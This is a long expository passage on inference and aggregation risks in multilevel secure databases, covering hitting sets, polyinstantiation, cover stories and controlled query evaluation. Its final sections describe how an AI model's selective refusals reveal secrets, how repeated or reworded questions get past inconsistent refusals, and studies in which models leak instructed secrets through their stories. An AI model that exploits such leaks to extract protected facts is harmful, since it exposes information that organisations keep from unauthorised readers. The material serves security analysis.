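Each file in a folder of documents may have a label or a list of permitted readers, but the folder has no declared links between files. One memo may refer to "Project 40" and another to "the desert tests", with nothing to show that these are the same work. The files do contain names, dates, invoice numbers, authors and ordinary sentences. An email might mention that invoice 7731 covers the Project 40 trials, while a spreadsheet lists invoice 7731 under a client's name. Together they link the client to Project 40, forming the same second path as ATC's tables.

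A language model could extract such statements and build a graph from them, with each link taking the label of the document it came from. A program could then run the old search on the graph. The graph would be less reliable than a schema, because the model might miss a link or treat two people with the same name as one. It would probably also contain far more paths, because almost any two projects in a firm share a building, a supplier or a date. Most of these connections reveal nothing, so somebody would have to decide whether each path amounts to the secret relationship, as DISSECT's users did. The model could help by reading the sentence behind each link and distinguishing, for example, a client who paid for a test from one who only watched it.

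Scanning only LOW documents would still not reveal that ATC wants to hide its sponsors, so ATC would have to give the search program either the HIGH links or a list of protected facts, as AERIE's designers proposed. Binns limited path length because people overlook long chains, but an assistant that searches repeatedly could find them, so the limit would have to be raised. Raising it would produce more false alarms.

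Repair would be cruder than in a database, where a designer can raise the label on one column. Raising the label on a forty-page report because of one sentence also hides the rest, unless somebody edits the report. ATC would also have to repeat the analysis constantly. The SRI researchers defended checking at design time partly because schemas seldom change, but any new email in a shared folder can add a link that no earlier search could have found.

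## Collections that are more sensitive than their items

Combining any number of LOW labels gives LOW, so a rule that makes a collection HIGH conflicts with the labels on its items. Ashby and colleagues distinguish two kinds of collection, a distinction they trace to work by Denning in 1987. In data association, the secret is a link between two different items, such as a name and a salary, and designers can remove the conflict. In cardinal aggregation, the secret lies in having many items of the same kind, such as the entries in a telephone book, and designers have no general remedy.

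Sushil Jajodia used the words differently in a paper in Burns's collection. He kept "aggregation" for cases like the telephone book and treated data association as a separate problem. He argued that the sensitive fact about names and salaries is who earns what, and that a person could have both lists without knowing it.

A data association rule specifies the secret it protects. At ATC, the secret is which client sponsors which project, so showing a user that link is direct disclosure. A cardinal rule is usually meant to prevent an inference, often one that nobody has written down.

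### Storing the link in its own table

ATC's HIGH table of sponsors, which pairs project numbers with client numbers, is an example of the remedy for data association. Denning and Teresa Lunt both proposed it. The same design works for two facts about one person, as in this example with three employees:

| Table | Label | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | LOW | (101, Adler), (102, Brook), (103, Chandra) |
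| Salaries | LOW | (s1, 48,000), (s2, 61,000), (s3, 90,000) |
| Pay links | HIGH | (101, s2), (102, s3), (103, s1) |

A LOW user can read all three names and all three salaries, but the LOW tables don't show which of the six possible pairings is correct. To find out, the user would have to join both tables to the pay links, which would give a result labeled LOW ⊕ LOW ⊕ HIGH = HIGH. The least upper bound now gives the right label because the designer has made the secret pairing an item with its own label, so the names and salaries can stay LOW.

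The design can still leak. If the salary keys followed the order of the employee numbers, a LOW user could match the two lists row by row. Another paper in Burns's collection, by Yazun Al-Eifan and T. Y. Lin, uses entropy, the measure behind INFER, to randomise the order of items. But random order doesn't disguise the values, and anyone who knows that Brook runs the firm will guess that Brook earns 90,000. Adding a start date to the salary table would also let a LOW user link the two lists again, as in the SRI example.

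A firm without a multilevel database can put ordinary permissions on the link table. This protection is weaker, because anyone allowed to read the table can pass its contents on. A link table also doesn't limit how many records a person can read. In an example from Ashby and colleagues, a firm can keep a budget clerk away from sales and cost data, but the clerk can still read every budget record. If the whole budget is more sensitive than any single line, the firm also has a cardinal aggregation problem.

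### Three lists and the secrets behind them

The usual example of cardinal aggregation is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Ashby and colleagues ask what the agency is trying to protect. It might be the total number of staff, the size of each office, the identity of certain employees or the agency's skills.

How many entries a user needs depends on what the user wants to learn. To estimate the total staff, a user needs most of the book, or perhaps just the highest extension number if the agency assigned extensions in order. To learn the size of one office, the user needs only that office's entries, which may be thirty out of five thousand. If the secret is one person's identity, a single entry may reveal it, in which case that entry should have been HIGH from the start.

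The Army's troop list is a harder case. Information about each Army organisation is unclassified, even where the organisation's mission is classified, but the list as a whole is classified. If the secret is the Army's capacity to fight, the combat units need protection, because what each type of unit can do is unclassified and a reader could use it to add up their strength. But a reader might also estimate fighting strength from the number of communications units, which depends partly on how many other units need to communicate. Any other group of units with a known relationship to combat could serve as well, possibly even medical or supply units, which seem much safer to list. Protecting the combat units is therefore not enough.

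In the third example, a report that one circuit in a network has failed is harmless, but a list of all current failures is sensitive, probably because it reveals where the network is weakest. An attacker with the full list may find a place where only one working circuit remains, and could cut off part of the network by attacking that circuit.

Ashby and colleagues suppose that an attacker who knows of only one or two failures can't do much, but that depends on the network. If a base has two circuits and one fails, an attacker who knows the layout can learn from a single report which circuit to attack. Twenty failures spread across well-connected parts of the network may reveal no such target. A list of failures also goes out of date as engineers repair the circuits, so yesterday's complete list may be less useful than one report from the last hour.

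The number of items does not reliably measure the danger in any of these examples, but real rules used numbers anyway. At the workshop whose papers Burns collected, Victoria Ashby, who had examined many classification guides, reported that some Army systems treated more than five records as secret and five or fewer as unclassified, and applied the same limit to sums and averages. Participants discussed switching off sums and averages for LOW users, limiting them to five records, and allowing only queries written in advance. Bill Maimone of Oracle suggested raising an alarm when a user asked for too many records.

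Some participants objected that the secret was what a reader could infer from the records, not the set of records itself. If so, the rule can be too strict for six records about six unrelated units, which may reveal nothing, and too lax for three records about the same operation, which may reveal its purpose.

### Lin's definition and the smallest set of upgrades

Lin, whose definition of inference Binns had argued against, put aggregation into mathematical form in a series of papers from 1989. Let λ(S) be the classification that a set of items S deserves in the real world. There is an aggregation problem when this differs from the least upper bound of the items' own labels:

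λ({x₁, …, xₙ}) ≠ λ(x₁) ⊕ … ⊕ λ(xₙ)

When the formula gives a collection the wrong label, the label is usually too low, but Lin also allowed for labels that are too high. For example, the average of a thousand HIGH salaries might be safe to publish at LOW, although the least upper bound of their labels is HIGH.

By this test, ATC's staff list and degree records are an aggregation problem, because together they deserve HIGH but their labels combine to LOW. The test doesn't depend on why they deserve HIGH, so it doesn't separate aggregation from inference as Ashby and colleagues do. It can also show that a label is wrong only after someone has decided the right one, λ(S).

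Lin called a set a simple aggregate if it deserves a higher label than its items' labels give and no smaller set within it does. Taking away any one item makes such a set harmless. A designer can therefore protect it by raising one item to HIGH, and with several overlapping sets one upgrade may do for more than one of them. Ashby and colleagues give an example with four simple aggregates, {A,B,C}, {A,C,F}, {D,F,Y,Z} and {E,F,G,H}. The table shows which raised items break each set:

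| Sensitive set | Raise A, F | Raise B, F | Raise C, F | Raise A, D, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A,B,C} | A | B | C | A |
| {A,C,F} | A, F | F | C, F | A |
| {D,F,Y,Z} | F | F | F | D |
| {E,F,G,H} | F | F | F | E |

F is in three of the four sets, so raising it leaves only {A,B,C}, which can be broken by raising any one of its members. Ashby and colleagues list A and F, and C and F, but omit B and F, which works equally well. No other pair works. Without F, a designer needs one item for the third set and a different one for the fourth, and neither breaks the first two.

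This is the minimum hitting set problem, which also made it hard to choose upgrades for inference channels. The smallest set of upgrades may not be the best. If every LOW user needs F, ATC might prefer to raise A, D and E and leave F LOW. Ashby and colleagues also mention the opposite extreme, in which A and F stay LOW and the other eight items become HIGH. The owner of the data has to decide whether LOW users need a few particular items or as many as possible.

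Lin extended the method to what he called towers. Suppose that A, B and C are each Unclassified, A and B together are Confidential, and all three together are Secret. Lin would classify B as Confidential and give Unclassified users a substitute for it, such as a cover story. That breaks up the tower, though what remains may still be a simple aggregate.

Frédéric Cuppens's method uses a logic of what a user knows and what the user has permission to know. It can prove whether a system's specification protects the aggregates listed in a security policy. Like Lin's method, it cannot find aggregates missing from the policy.

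Later work on language models also uses hitting sets. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) uses them in a tool that helps people and firms change their public records so that readers can no longer infer private facts. The tool replaces revealing statements with true but vaguer ones. In tests with synthetic firms, four language models could no longer infer any fact that had been carried by only one item in the record, and the edits cost 40 per cent less than deletion. But when only one item can be changed, there is no choice of hitting set, so the result doesn't show how well the tool would handle overlapping sets like Lin's.

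### Limiting how much one user can hold

Lin intended his method for data association, and it doesn't help with quantity. Suppose there are 1,000 items and any collection of more than 300 is sensitive. Every set of 301 items is then a simple aggregate, and there are more than 10²⁶⁰ such sets. The smallest hitting set is easy to find because all the items are alike, but it is useless because the designer would have to raise 700 of the 1,000 items to HIGH. If 301 items stayed LOW, a LOW user could collect them.

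Lunt suggested dividing the data among users instead. In Ashby and colleagues' example, the 1,000 items go into ten blocks of 100, and each user may open three blocks. No user can then hold more than 300 items, but every item remains available to at least one user.

Two users who share their blocks can hold 600. Even if two of their three blocks are the same, they have 400 between them, which is over the limit. Four users are enough to collect everything. The database can't prevent this because it controls who may open a block but not what people do with the contents.

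The arrangement hinders honest users every day. An employee who needs a particular item will find it in a closed block seven times out of ten, unless somebody has matched the blocks to people's jobs. Somebody must then redo the matching when people change jobs or the data grows. Blocks that follow subject matter, with budgets in one and sales in another, are easier to assign, but they still let a user collect everything of one kind.

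Other designs control what each query can return. A view is a stored query that shows part of a database. A designer can use views to show LOW users counts and averages without individual records, or to show them only a few records at a time, though users can then collect more by making repeated requests. Wilson proposed in 1988 that a view that returns a large part of an aggregate should be HIGH. This labels large answers correctly, but it works only if LOW users can't write their own queries, or if somebody reviews the results before those users see them.

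A stricter approach is to classify every item as HIGH and release items one at a time. Ashby and colleagues compare this to telephoning an organisation's operator. The operator will give out an employee's number if the caller knows the person's name and where they work, but won't hand over the whole directory. This method suits telephone numbers because people usually want one at a time, but it would not suit an analyst who needs hundreds of records quickly.

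In *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) argued that a designer should be able to name specific secrets in a database and limit how much of each one a user receives. The designer defines each secret as a view, called a sensitive concept, and gives it a threshold. The system then records which rows within that concept each user has seen.

Suppose ATC has one table of employees, with columns for project, building and degree. It makes the degrees of people on Project 40 a sensitive concept, with a threshold of four. A LOW user asks for everyone with a doctorate in infrared optics and gets thirty rows, three of them from Project 40, so the user's count is three. The same user then asks for everyone in Building 2 and gets two people from Project 40, one of whom was in the first answer. The count rises to four, not five, because the system counts each row only once.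 The system will refuse any query that would reveal a fifth.

Neither query mentioned Project 40. Motro and colleagues designed the method to catch queries that "nibble" at a secret without resembling it, as well as long sequences of small requests. The method also covers equivalent descriptions. For example, if everybody in Division A works in Building 1, and the employees in Building 1 are a sensitive concept, a query about Division A also counts.

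This suits ATC much better than a general limit. A rule that allows 300 records would let a user read all eleven from one project, enough to guess the technology. But the published method covers only a single table and queries that combine simple conditions such as "building = 2", although its inventors expected to extend it. It keeps a separate count for each user, so colleagues can still pool their answers. It also needs a query history, though Motro and colleagues report that they can keep one accurately and efficiently. ATC would also still have to explain why it chose four.

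### An unsound policy with a practical purpose

Ashby and colleagues cite a position paper on aggregation that Catherine Meadows wrote for a 1990 workshop for the view that cardinal aggregation policies are fundamentally unsound. They add that nobody should be surprised if researchers can't find an effective way to enforce an unsound policy.

They don't set out her argument, but such a policy is clearly flawed, because it lets every LOW user read each item but forbids the same user to have them all. An organisation can enforce both rules only if it knows everything each user has read and can stop users from talking to each other. With ordinary labels it needs to do neither, because a LOW user may read any LOW item, whatever they have already read and whoever they talk to.

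The individual items stay LOW because the organisation couldn't function if they were HIGH. A switchboard has to give out telephone numbers, and engineers need to report a failed circuit to repair crews and telephone companies who have no clearance. The Army would find it hard to move supplies if the existence of each unit were secret. The collection still has to be HIGH, because otherwise anyone could copy it in a minute. Ashby and colleagues trace most cardinal policies to this conflict between protecting information and dealing efficiently with outsiders.

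Meadows is right that the policy can't give the kind of guarantee that labels give, and the reply doesn't supply one. But a rule that makes copying slow and conspicuous still has some value. Suppose an outsider can get twenty numbers a day from the switchboard without arousing suspicion. A directory of 5,000 entries would take 250 working days, and many entries would be out of date by the end. The protection depends on how quickly and quietly someone can ask, so the policy loses much of its value when a program does the asking.

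### Why the Chinese Wall is a different policy

In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash published the Chinese Wall policy, which people often take for an aggregation rule. It concerns analysts who advise competing companies. An analyst at a financial firm who has read one bank's confidential plans must not advise a rival bank, but may advise an oil company.

At the start, the analyst may open either bank's file. Opening one blocks access to the other, so the analyst's permissions depend on what they have already read. This resembles the scheme of Motro and colleagues, and it seems to allow each file separately but forbid the two together.

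The Chinese Wall policy stops an analyst who has opened one company's file from opening a competitor's. Ashby and colleagues argue that this is an access control policy, not an aggregation policy, because nobody considers the two files together more sensitive than either alone. They compare it to a system of compartments in which each person may be cleared for only one, and chooses it by opening the first file. Under an aggregation policy, by contrast, the full telephone book is labeled HIGH, and anyone with a HIGH clearance may read it. A higher clearance would not help the analyst, because the problem is a conflict of interest.

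To set up a Chinese Wall, a firm needs a list of which clients compete with each other, and it can usually write one. It doesn't have to work out how many pages of a bank's file would reveal a secret.

### Public sources and the mosaic argument

Governments worried about collections of harmless facts long before they had multilevel databases. In 1951 Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), asked five other Yale historians to describe the strength and organisation of the American armed forces from public sources alone. Robin Winks tells the story in *Cloak and Gown* (1987). Kent judged the result to be about 90 per cent accurate, and the agency kept the report from circulating. President Truman mentioned the study that October while defending an order that extended classification to civilian agencies.

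The historians had in effect compiled a troop list. No limit on database queries would have stopped them, because the items were already in libraries. Still, Kent could measure their accuracy only because he could compare their report with the truth, and a foreign reader would not have known which tenth of it was wrong.

American courts met the same idea in disputes over whether the government had to release information. Officials argued that an item that looked trivial to a judge could complete a picture for a foreign intelligence service, like a tile in a mosaic. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning when it let the agency withhold the names of researchers who had worked on a secret programme of behavioural experiments. In 2003 a federal appeals court let the government withhold the names of people detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government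 had argued that a full list would help terrorist groups work out how the investigation was proceeding.

David Pozen criticised this line of cases in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. He accepted that adversaries combine small facts, but objected to how agencies and courts used the idea. An agency can claim that almost any document might complete an adversary's mosaic, and a judge who doesn't know what the adversary already has can't disprove this. Pozen thought the argument invited abuse and excessive secrecy, and he wanted judges to examine it more closely.

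In Lin's example, a designer can justify raising F's classification by pointing to three named sets that F would complete. A weak mosaic claim doesn't identify any such set. An agency that withholds a document as a possible tile is also restricting one item to protect a collection, but it may not have identified the collection. If it hasn't, nobody can check whether the item matters, whether withholding another would work as well, or whether the adversary can get the same fact elsewhere.

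### The American rule on compilations

Section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009), the current US rule, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. A large number of items is not enough by itself.

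The ordinary standards are fairly demanding. An original classification authority, an official who can classify information for the first time, must decide that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. The order forbids classifying information if there is significant doubt about whether to do so.

The words "association or relationship" describe the names and salaries well, but they fit the telephone book only if somebody can say what the whole book reveals that the entries do not. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) requires the combined portions of a compilation to reveal "something new". It tells officials to avoid classifying a compilation merely because it puts a significant amount of information in one place, unless they can explain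 the damage to national security.

This is close to the objection that participants raised in 1991 to the Army's limit of five records. An official who wanted that limit today would have to explain what the sixth record reveals. The manual also requires specific, clear guidance on compilations in each programme's classification guide, so that other staff know what to mark and at what level. Ashby had found the guides of her day too vague for a database designer to use. Officials may still be unable to meet this requirement, since for the troop list they would have to foresee every group of units that indicates fighting strength.

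The manual also prohibits public release of the guides themselves, even when they are unclassified, and officials may give them additional protection. Unclassified statements about what a programme keeps secret can together point to the programme's critical information.

Eleven days after the manual took effect, the Army's chief information officer issued a procedure for combining data. The U.S. Army's *Data Aggregation Framework* (2025) applies when an office joins two data products, deploys a new one or develops a system, among other occasions. The office that combines the data leads a review in six steps:

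1. Identify the data, its intended uses and the risks.
2. Assess the risks and the existing protections.
3. Determine how sensitive the combined data is.
4. Check the planned uses again and write a data protection agreement.
5. Put the protections in place.
6. Monitor them and reassess them every year.

During the first step, the office must tell the relevant classification authority if a guide may need changing. If reviewers disagree about the sensitivity of the result, they refer the question to a higher board. The framework therefore makes somebody responsible for examining the combination, which ATC's separate departments never did. It does not provide a test for when a combination is too sensitive.

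### When an assistant makes the compilation

By early 2024, an audience member at a Defense Department symposium had asked Xavier Lugo, who led the department's generative AI task force, about language models that combine unclassified data and unintentionally reveal classified information (DefenseScoop, 2024). Lugo said the question was a popular one.

Official guidance on AI has since concentrated on what people put into the systems. In a notice dated 30 March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office at the US National Archives (ISOO 2026) prohibited agency staff from entering classified or other controlled information into AI systems connected to the internet or to other environments without the necessary approval or protection. The notice confirms that Executive Order 13526, which includes the rule on compilations, still applies, but it does not mention compilations or explain how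 to apply that rule to a model's answers.

An employee might give a public chatbot thirty unclassified reports, none of which the notice prohibits individually. If an authority had already classified that combination, entering it would break the rules, but a filter that checked one report at a time would miss the violation. If no authority had considered the combination, the employee would have no decision to follow.

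Executive Order 13526 has a procedure for new information that someone without classification authority believes should be classified. That person must protect the information and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The procedure could work for an analyst who notices, while writing a report, that several harmless facts combine into a dangerous one. But an assistant may show the same conclusion to an uncleared user within seconds, before anyone with classification authority knows it exists.

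The Army's procedure has a similar timing problem. An office can review a planned connection between personnel and travel records, but when an assistant can search both, each question may combine different records, and nobody can hold a six-step review for every question. The Army lets system owners comply by certifying each year that, among other things, the system has current approval to operate and controls protect its data. This certification covers the whole system, and an owner could sign it without knowing which combinations users will ask for.

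Cardinal rules are even easier for an assistant to defeat. Suppose ATC classifies its staff directory as HIGH but leaves ordinary email LOW. Most messages end with the sender's name, office and telephone extension. An assistant with access to a shared mailbox could extract these and produce most of the directory in response to one request, using only messages the user was allowed to read. Marking the directory file HIGH would give ATC no control over the copy the assistant assembled.

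## Polyinstantiation, cover stories and what a refusal reveals

A clerk at ATC with LOW clearance registers a new project as number 52. The clerk can't see that a HIGH project already has that number. An ordinary database allows only one row per key, so it would reject the entry, and the clerk would learn that a hidden Project 52 exists. If the database instead overwrote the old row, the clerk would unknowingly destroy HIGH data.

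A HIGH user who wants to change a LOW row causes similar trouble. Putting the secret value in the LOW row would break the rule against writing down. Raising the row's label would hide it from LOW users, who could infer from its disappearance that something had happened. ATC could always refuse the HIGH user's change and always let the LOW user overwrite. Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues considered this rule in *Polyinstantiation Issues in Multilevel Secure Database Management Systems* (1996). The rule keeps the secret, but HIGH users lose data and can't do their work.

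### Two rows with the same key

The SeaView project kept both rows. Its designers made the label part of the key, so the database treats (52, LOW) and (52, HIGH) as different keys. Each number still identifies one row at each level, and the clerk's entry goes through as if the HIGH row did not exist. The designers called this polyinstantiation, which means keeping several versions of one record, told apart by classification.

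Polyinstantiation can also support a cover story, a false but plausible value for users who may not see the true one. Blaustein and colleagues give the example of Flight 007, with the label of each value in brackets:

| Flight | Origin | Destination | Cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 007 (Secret) | Roswell (Secret) | Area 51 (Secret) | Weather balloon debris (Secret) |
| 007 (Secret) | Roswell (Secret) | Area 51 (Secret) | Alien spacecraft debris (Top Secret) |

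Secret is the LOW level here and Top Secret is HIGH. The ground crew have Secret clearances. They may learn the cargo's size and weight and even watch it being loaded, so an empty cargo field would make them curious. Listing the cargo as a weather balloon gives them an explanation.

This is element polyinstantiation. The key has the same label in both rows, so both describe the same flight, and only another value differs. In tuple polyinstantiation, the key has different labels, as with Project 52. The two rows may then describe two different projects that share a number, or one project and its cover story, and the table doesn't show which. All the commercial products that the government had evaluated by 1996 put a single label on each row, which removes the distinction between the two kinds, so even the Flight 007 rows could describe two flights.

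The database creates the second Project 52 row automatically to avoid revealing a collision, while a HIGH user creates the second Flight 007 row intentionally. Burns, who collected the 1991 workshop papers, was among those who thought cover stories were the only good reason for polyinstantiation. Wiseman argued that it was a poor technique even for cover stories, because accidental ones are difficult to keep out.

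### Five rows, none of them reliable

Blaustein and colleagues illustrate the cost with a table of starships:

| Starship | Objective | Destination | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Spying | Talos | Top Secret |
| Enterprise | Exploration | Rigel | Secret |
| Enterprise | Exploration | Talos | Unclassified |
| Defiant | Repair | Talos | Secret |
| Defiant | (blank) | Talos | Unclassified |

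The Enterprise is really going to Rigel to spy, but no row records both the destination and the objective, because one operator entered the new objective while mistakenly logged in at Top Secret and another entered the new destination at Secret. An Unclassified user also registered a new supply ship called Defiant, unaware that a secret military ship already had that name.

Now suppose enemies attack Talos, and a user with Top Secret clearance must find out which ships are near. Laurence Cholvy and Frédéric Cuppens suggested treating the highest-level version as the most reliable and the others as cover stories. That rule would wrongly count the Enterprise, which is going elsewhere, and would count one Defiant when there are two. A cover story, a login mistake and a reused name all look the same in the table. Somebody has to clean up such rows regularly. The Informix and Sybase products had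 no tools for this, even though neither let customers switch polyinstantiation off.

### What the alternatives give up

SeaView's original rules made the clutter worse. If a Secret user changed the Enterprise's mission from exploring Talos to spying at Rigel, the database also stored "exploring Rigel" and "spying at Talos", in case the old and new values belonged together. With four levels and a different mission at each, a Top Secret user would see sixteen missions, twelve of which nobody had entered. Jajodia and Sandhu proposed dropping the requirement that produced these extra missions.

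Other designers tried to avoid extra rows or make them easier to interpret:

| Approach | What it does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation (SeaView) | Stores combinations of LOW and HIGH values as separate rows | A clear record of what anyone actually entered |
| Derived values | Keeps one row per level and fills gaps in the HIGH row from the LOW one | Use with labels that have no single ranking |
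| Belief-based reading | Shows users every row they may read and lets them ask who believes it | Separate labels for the non-key values in a row |
| Insert-low | Keeps one row and hides its HIGH values from LOW users | Cover stories, and secrecy about the existence of a HIGH value |
| Prevention | Keeps keys unique and marks a LOW field "restricted" before anyone enters a HIGH value | Cover stories, and secrecy about the existence of a HIGH value |

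An Air Force transport system used derived values. Its HIGH rows stored only what differed from the LOW rows, and HIGH users saw one merged row. But when the database joined two tables by key and label, it could lose a HIGH row if the second table held only LOW data. The developers had to do the joins in separate software.

In the belief-based design, a HIGH user can ask where LOW users think the Enterprise is going, which is useful to anyone who has to keep a cover story consistent in conversation. It doesn't help if users at one level have made a mistake.

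To prevent polyinstantiation, an organisation must avoid duplicate keys, for example by reserving keys that start with certain letters for secret ships. To enter a secret destination, a HIGH user first logs in at LOW and marks the field "restricted". This tells LOW users that a secret exists, but a person has chosen to disclose that. A malicious program could use a covert channel to signal without a user's knowledge, but it can't use the mark that way. Blaustein and colleagues describe the aim of such designs as a more "honest" database.

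Sandhu and Jajodia later combined the two ideas. A designer could allow cover stories in some fields and use "restricted" in the others. This seems the most sensible of the designs, because a cover story would exist only if a HIGH user deliberately entered one.

### What a cover story leaves exposed

Polyinstantiation closes channels that the database's own behaviour creates, such as a rejected entry or a vanishing row. It can also give LOW users a false premise to reason from, but it does not stop them from drawing correct inferences from true LOW data.

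Suppose ATC adds a LOW entry saying that its sensor project is developing a radar. A user who reads only that entry will probably believe it. But the degree records still point to a cooled infrared sensor, so a user who has read them has a reason to doubt the entry, unless ATC also invents new degrees for its staff.

A cover story can work against an abductive channel, because a false explanation may fit the evidence well enough, but it works badly against a deductive one. If LOW tables of test rigs prove that the project is building an infrared sensor, the radar entry contradicts the proof. The user then learns what the technology is and that ATC wants to hide it.

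Cover stories are most useful when the evidence is already public and giving it a higher label would no longer help. If a client has published a staff list, ATC can still offer another explanation for what the list shows. Garvey and Lunt proposed this approach in a 1991 paper on cover stories.

### Refusing and lying as answers

A database can also protect a secret when it answers a question. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied this in 1983, and the approach became known as controlled query evaluation. As Biskup and Weibert describe it in *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation*, an administrator lists the facts to protect, and a program called a censor checks each question:

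1. The censor keeps a log of what the user presumably knew at the start and what the database has said since.
2. It works out which possible answers, added to the log, would imply a protected fact.
3. If the true answer is dangerous, it refuses or lies. It may also have to do so when the true answer is harmless.
4. It adds the answer to the log, including a false answer, because the user will believe it.

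The method is safe if the user can never be certain that a protected fact is true. For each protected fact, there must be another possible database in which the fact isn't true and which would have given the same answers.

Refusing only when the answer is dangerous fails this test. Suppose a LOW user asks whether the project is building a cooled infrared sensor, and the censor refuses only if the answer is yes. A user who knows the rule can infer "yes" from the refusal. The censor must therefore sometimes refuse when the answer is harmless. If the database always contains the answer, the censor has to refuse on "no" as well as "yes".

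Many databases have gaps, so "I don't know" is a third possible answer. The censor can then refuse when the answer is "yes" or "I don't know" and answer truthfully when it is "no", so a refusal no longer proves "yes". Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, found the fewest extra refusals needed to keep a known list of secrets safe. They also showed that a truthful "I don't know" can be dangerous, because a user may infer something from the gap.

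Their example of a related problem is a man called Jim, who goes to a football match when he should be doing housework. Jim must not tell his wife the score, or even let her learn that he knows it, because then she would know where he had been. Refusing to discuss the match would hardly help him.

Unlike a refusal, a lie goes unnoticed by the user. If only "yes" is dangerous, the censor can replace it with "I don't know" and give the true answer in the other two cases. But sometimes no lie is safe. Suppose a LOW user knows that an ATC project uses one of two technologies, and ATC wants to hide which. If the user asks about the first, "yes" reveals the first and "no" reveals the second. "I don't know" is also unsafe if ATC leaves the technology blank only for projects with a secret government sponsor, because it implies that this project has one. *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup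 and Weibert, 2005) calls this a "hopeless situation". Its combined method lies when a safe lie exists and refuses when all three answers are dangerous, whatever the true answer is.

Whether refusing is better than lying depends partly on what the user knows. *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) considers the case where the censor hides both a fact and its opposite, and users don't know which facts it protects. Refusal can then protect the same secrets as lying and give more useful answers. Biskup and Piero Bonatti later studied other cases, including users who know what is secret, for whom the censor has to be stricter. Refusal also means that every answer the user gets is true. Biskup and Weibert point out that this matters in a hospital, where staff use the answers to choose medication.

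AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* (2024) presents a version of these methods with more expressive rules about what to protect.

### Two questions and a leaking denial

Databases that release only statistics, such as totals, have the same difficulty with refusals. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example from Kobbi Nissim that needs only two questions. Suppose ATC lets a user ask about groups of employees but must not reveal any individual's bonus. The user asks for the total of three bonuses and learns that it is $15,000. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the database refuses.

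The three bonuses total 15, so the largest can't be less than 5. If it were more than 5, the answer would have been safe, because the user couldn't tell who had received it. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that all three bonuses are exactly 5.

A refusal can also make a later answer unsafe. Suppose employees A, B and C each have a performance score from 0 to 100, and ATC wants to stop anyone from narrowing a score to a range of one point. A user asks for the total of A and B, and the database refuses. The user can infer that both scores are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100, since any other total would have been safe to give. The user then asks for the total of B and C, and the database answers 50. B can't be 99 or more if the total is 50, so A and B are each at most 1, and C is between 49 and 50. The answer of 50 would have been safe on its own, but the database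 didn't account for what its earlier refusal had revealed.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) gave a solution in which the program that decides whether to answer may use the questions and the previous answers, but not the data behind the new answer. A user could then predict each refusal, so the refusal reveals nothing new about the data.

In the bonus example, a total of 15 allows three equal bonuses, so such a program refuses to give the largest, whatever the bonuses are. If they are 2, 4 and 9, it withholds a harmless answer. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes working out everything that a refusal reveals and including it in later checks. In the second example, that would prevent the database from answering 50.

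### When an assistant won't discuss something

Suppose ATC adds a filter to its assistant, with a list of each project's critical technology, to block any draft answer that names the right one. A LOW user who has narrowed one project's critical technology to eight possibilities asks about each in turn. The assistant discusses seven of them but says it can't discuss the cooled infrared sensor, so the user learns that the sensor is the critical technology.

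The filter leaks because it uses HIGH data to decide when to refuse. Following Kenthapadi and colleagues, ATC could instead refuse every question about any project's technology, without consulting the list. This would deny answers to people who ask about projects whose technology isn't secret. It would also miss a question such as "What cooling equipment will this team need?", so ATC would have to define the forbidden subject broadly.

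A refusal must also be consistent. If a language model declines a question ninety-nine times and answers it on the hundredth, a user can get the answer by repeating the question. Rewording it may also work. A database censor follows a fixed rule, so its designer can prove that it is safe, but an instruction in a model's prompt gives no such assurance.

### Models that know a secret

ATC could also give the model the secret with an instruction not to reveal it. In 2024 tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues, models disclosed private information 39 to 57 per cent of the time despite such instructions. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, looked for subtler leaks. They gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked them to write a short story. A model then read two stories written by models given different secret words and tried to pick the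 one that matched a particular word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

The secret word never appeared in a story, but for five of the seven models the guesser was right 64 to 79 per cent of the time. One model with the secret "violin" described a slender stringed instrument and a bow. In a harder test, the guesser had no list of candidates and named the word within twenty guesses for 45 of 210 stories. ATC's user has a list of eight technologies, so the easier test is closer to the user's position.

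Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid anything associated with the secret. The guesser could name only 2 words out of 210. But for six of the models, when the guesser compared two stories, it picked the wrong one so often that reversing its choices would work well. When told to hide "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man smashing plates and driving at over ninety miles an hour.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories revealed the secret differently. Under the stricter instruction, it set ten or eleven of its fifteen stories in a lighthouse for every secret except "lighthouse", for which it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Someone who had read several of the stories could infer that secret from the missing lighthouse, much as the user in the bonus example learned from a missing answer.

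Short jokes didn't leak the secrets. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for eleven of the fifteen secrets, and a response that stays the same whatever the secret is reveals nothing about it. A decoy, which works rather like a cover story, also helped some models. When Llama 4 was told to focus on another word, the guesser's success rate with the real secret fell from 79 to 51 per cent, but the guesser detected the decoy 71 per cent of the time.

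Single words and short stories are very different from ATC's files. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 leaked clearly, and answers about work may be more like essays than stories. Leakage also varied by model. Neither of the two other models that read GPT-5.4's stories could match them to their secrets better than chance. But in two model families, larger models leaked more than small ones, so a more capable model may still leak. ATC can avoid this risk by keeping the technology's name out of the model's input, though the model may still infer the name from the degree records.

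### Two versions of one fact, and the case for honesty

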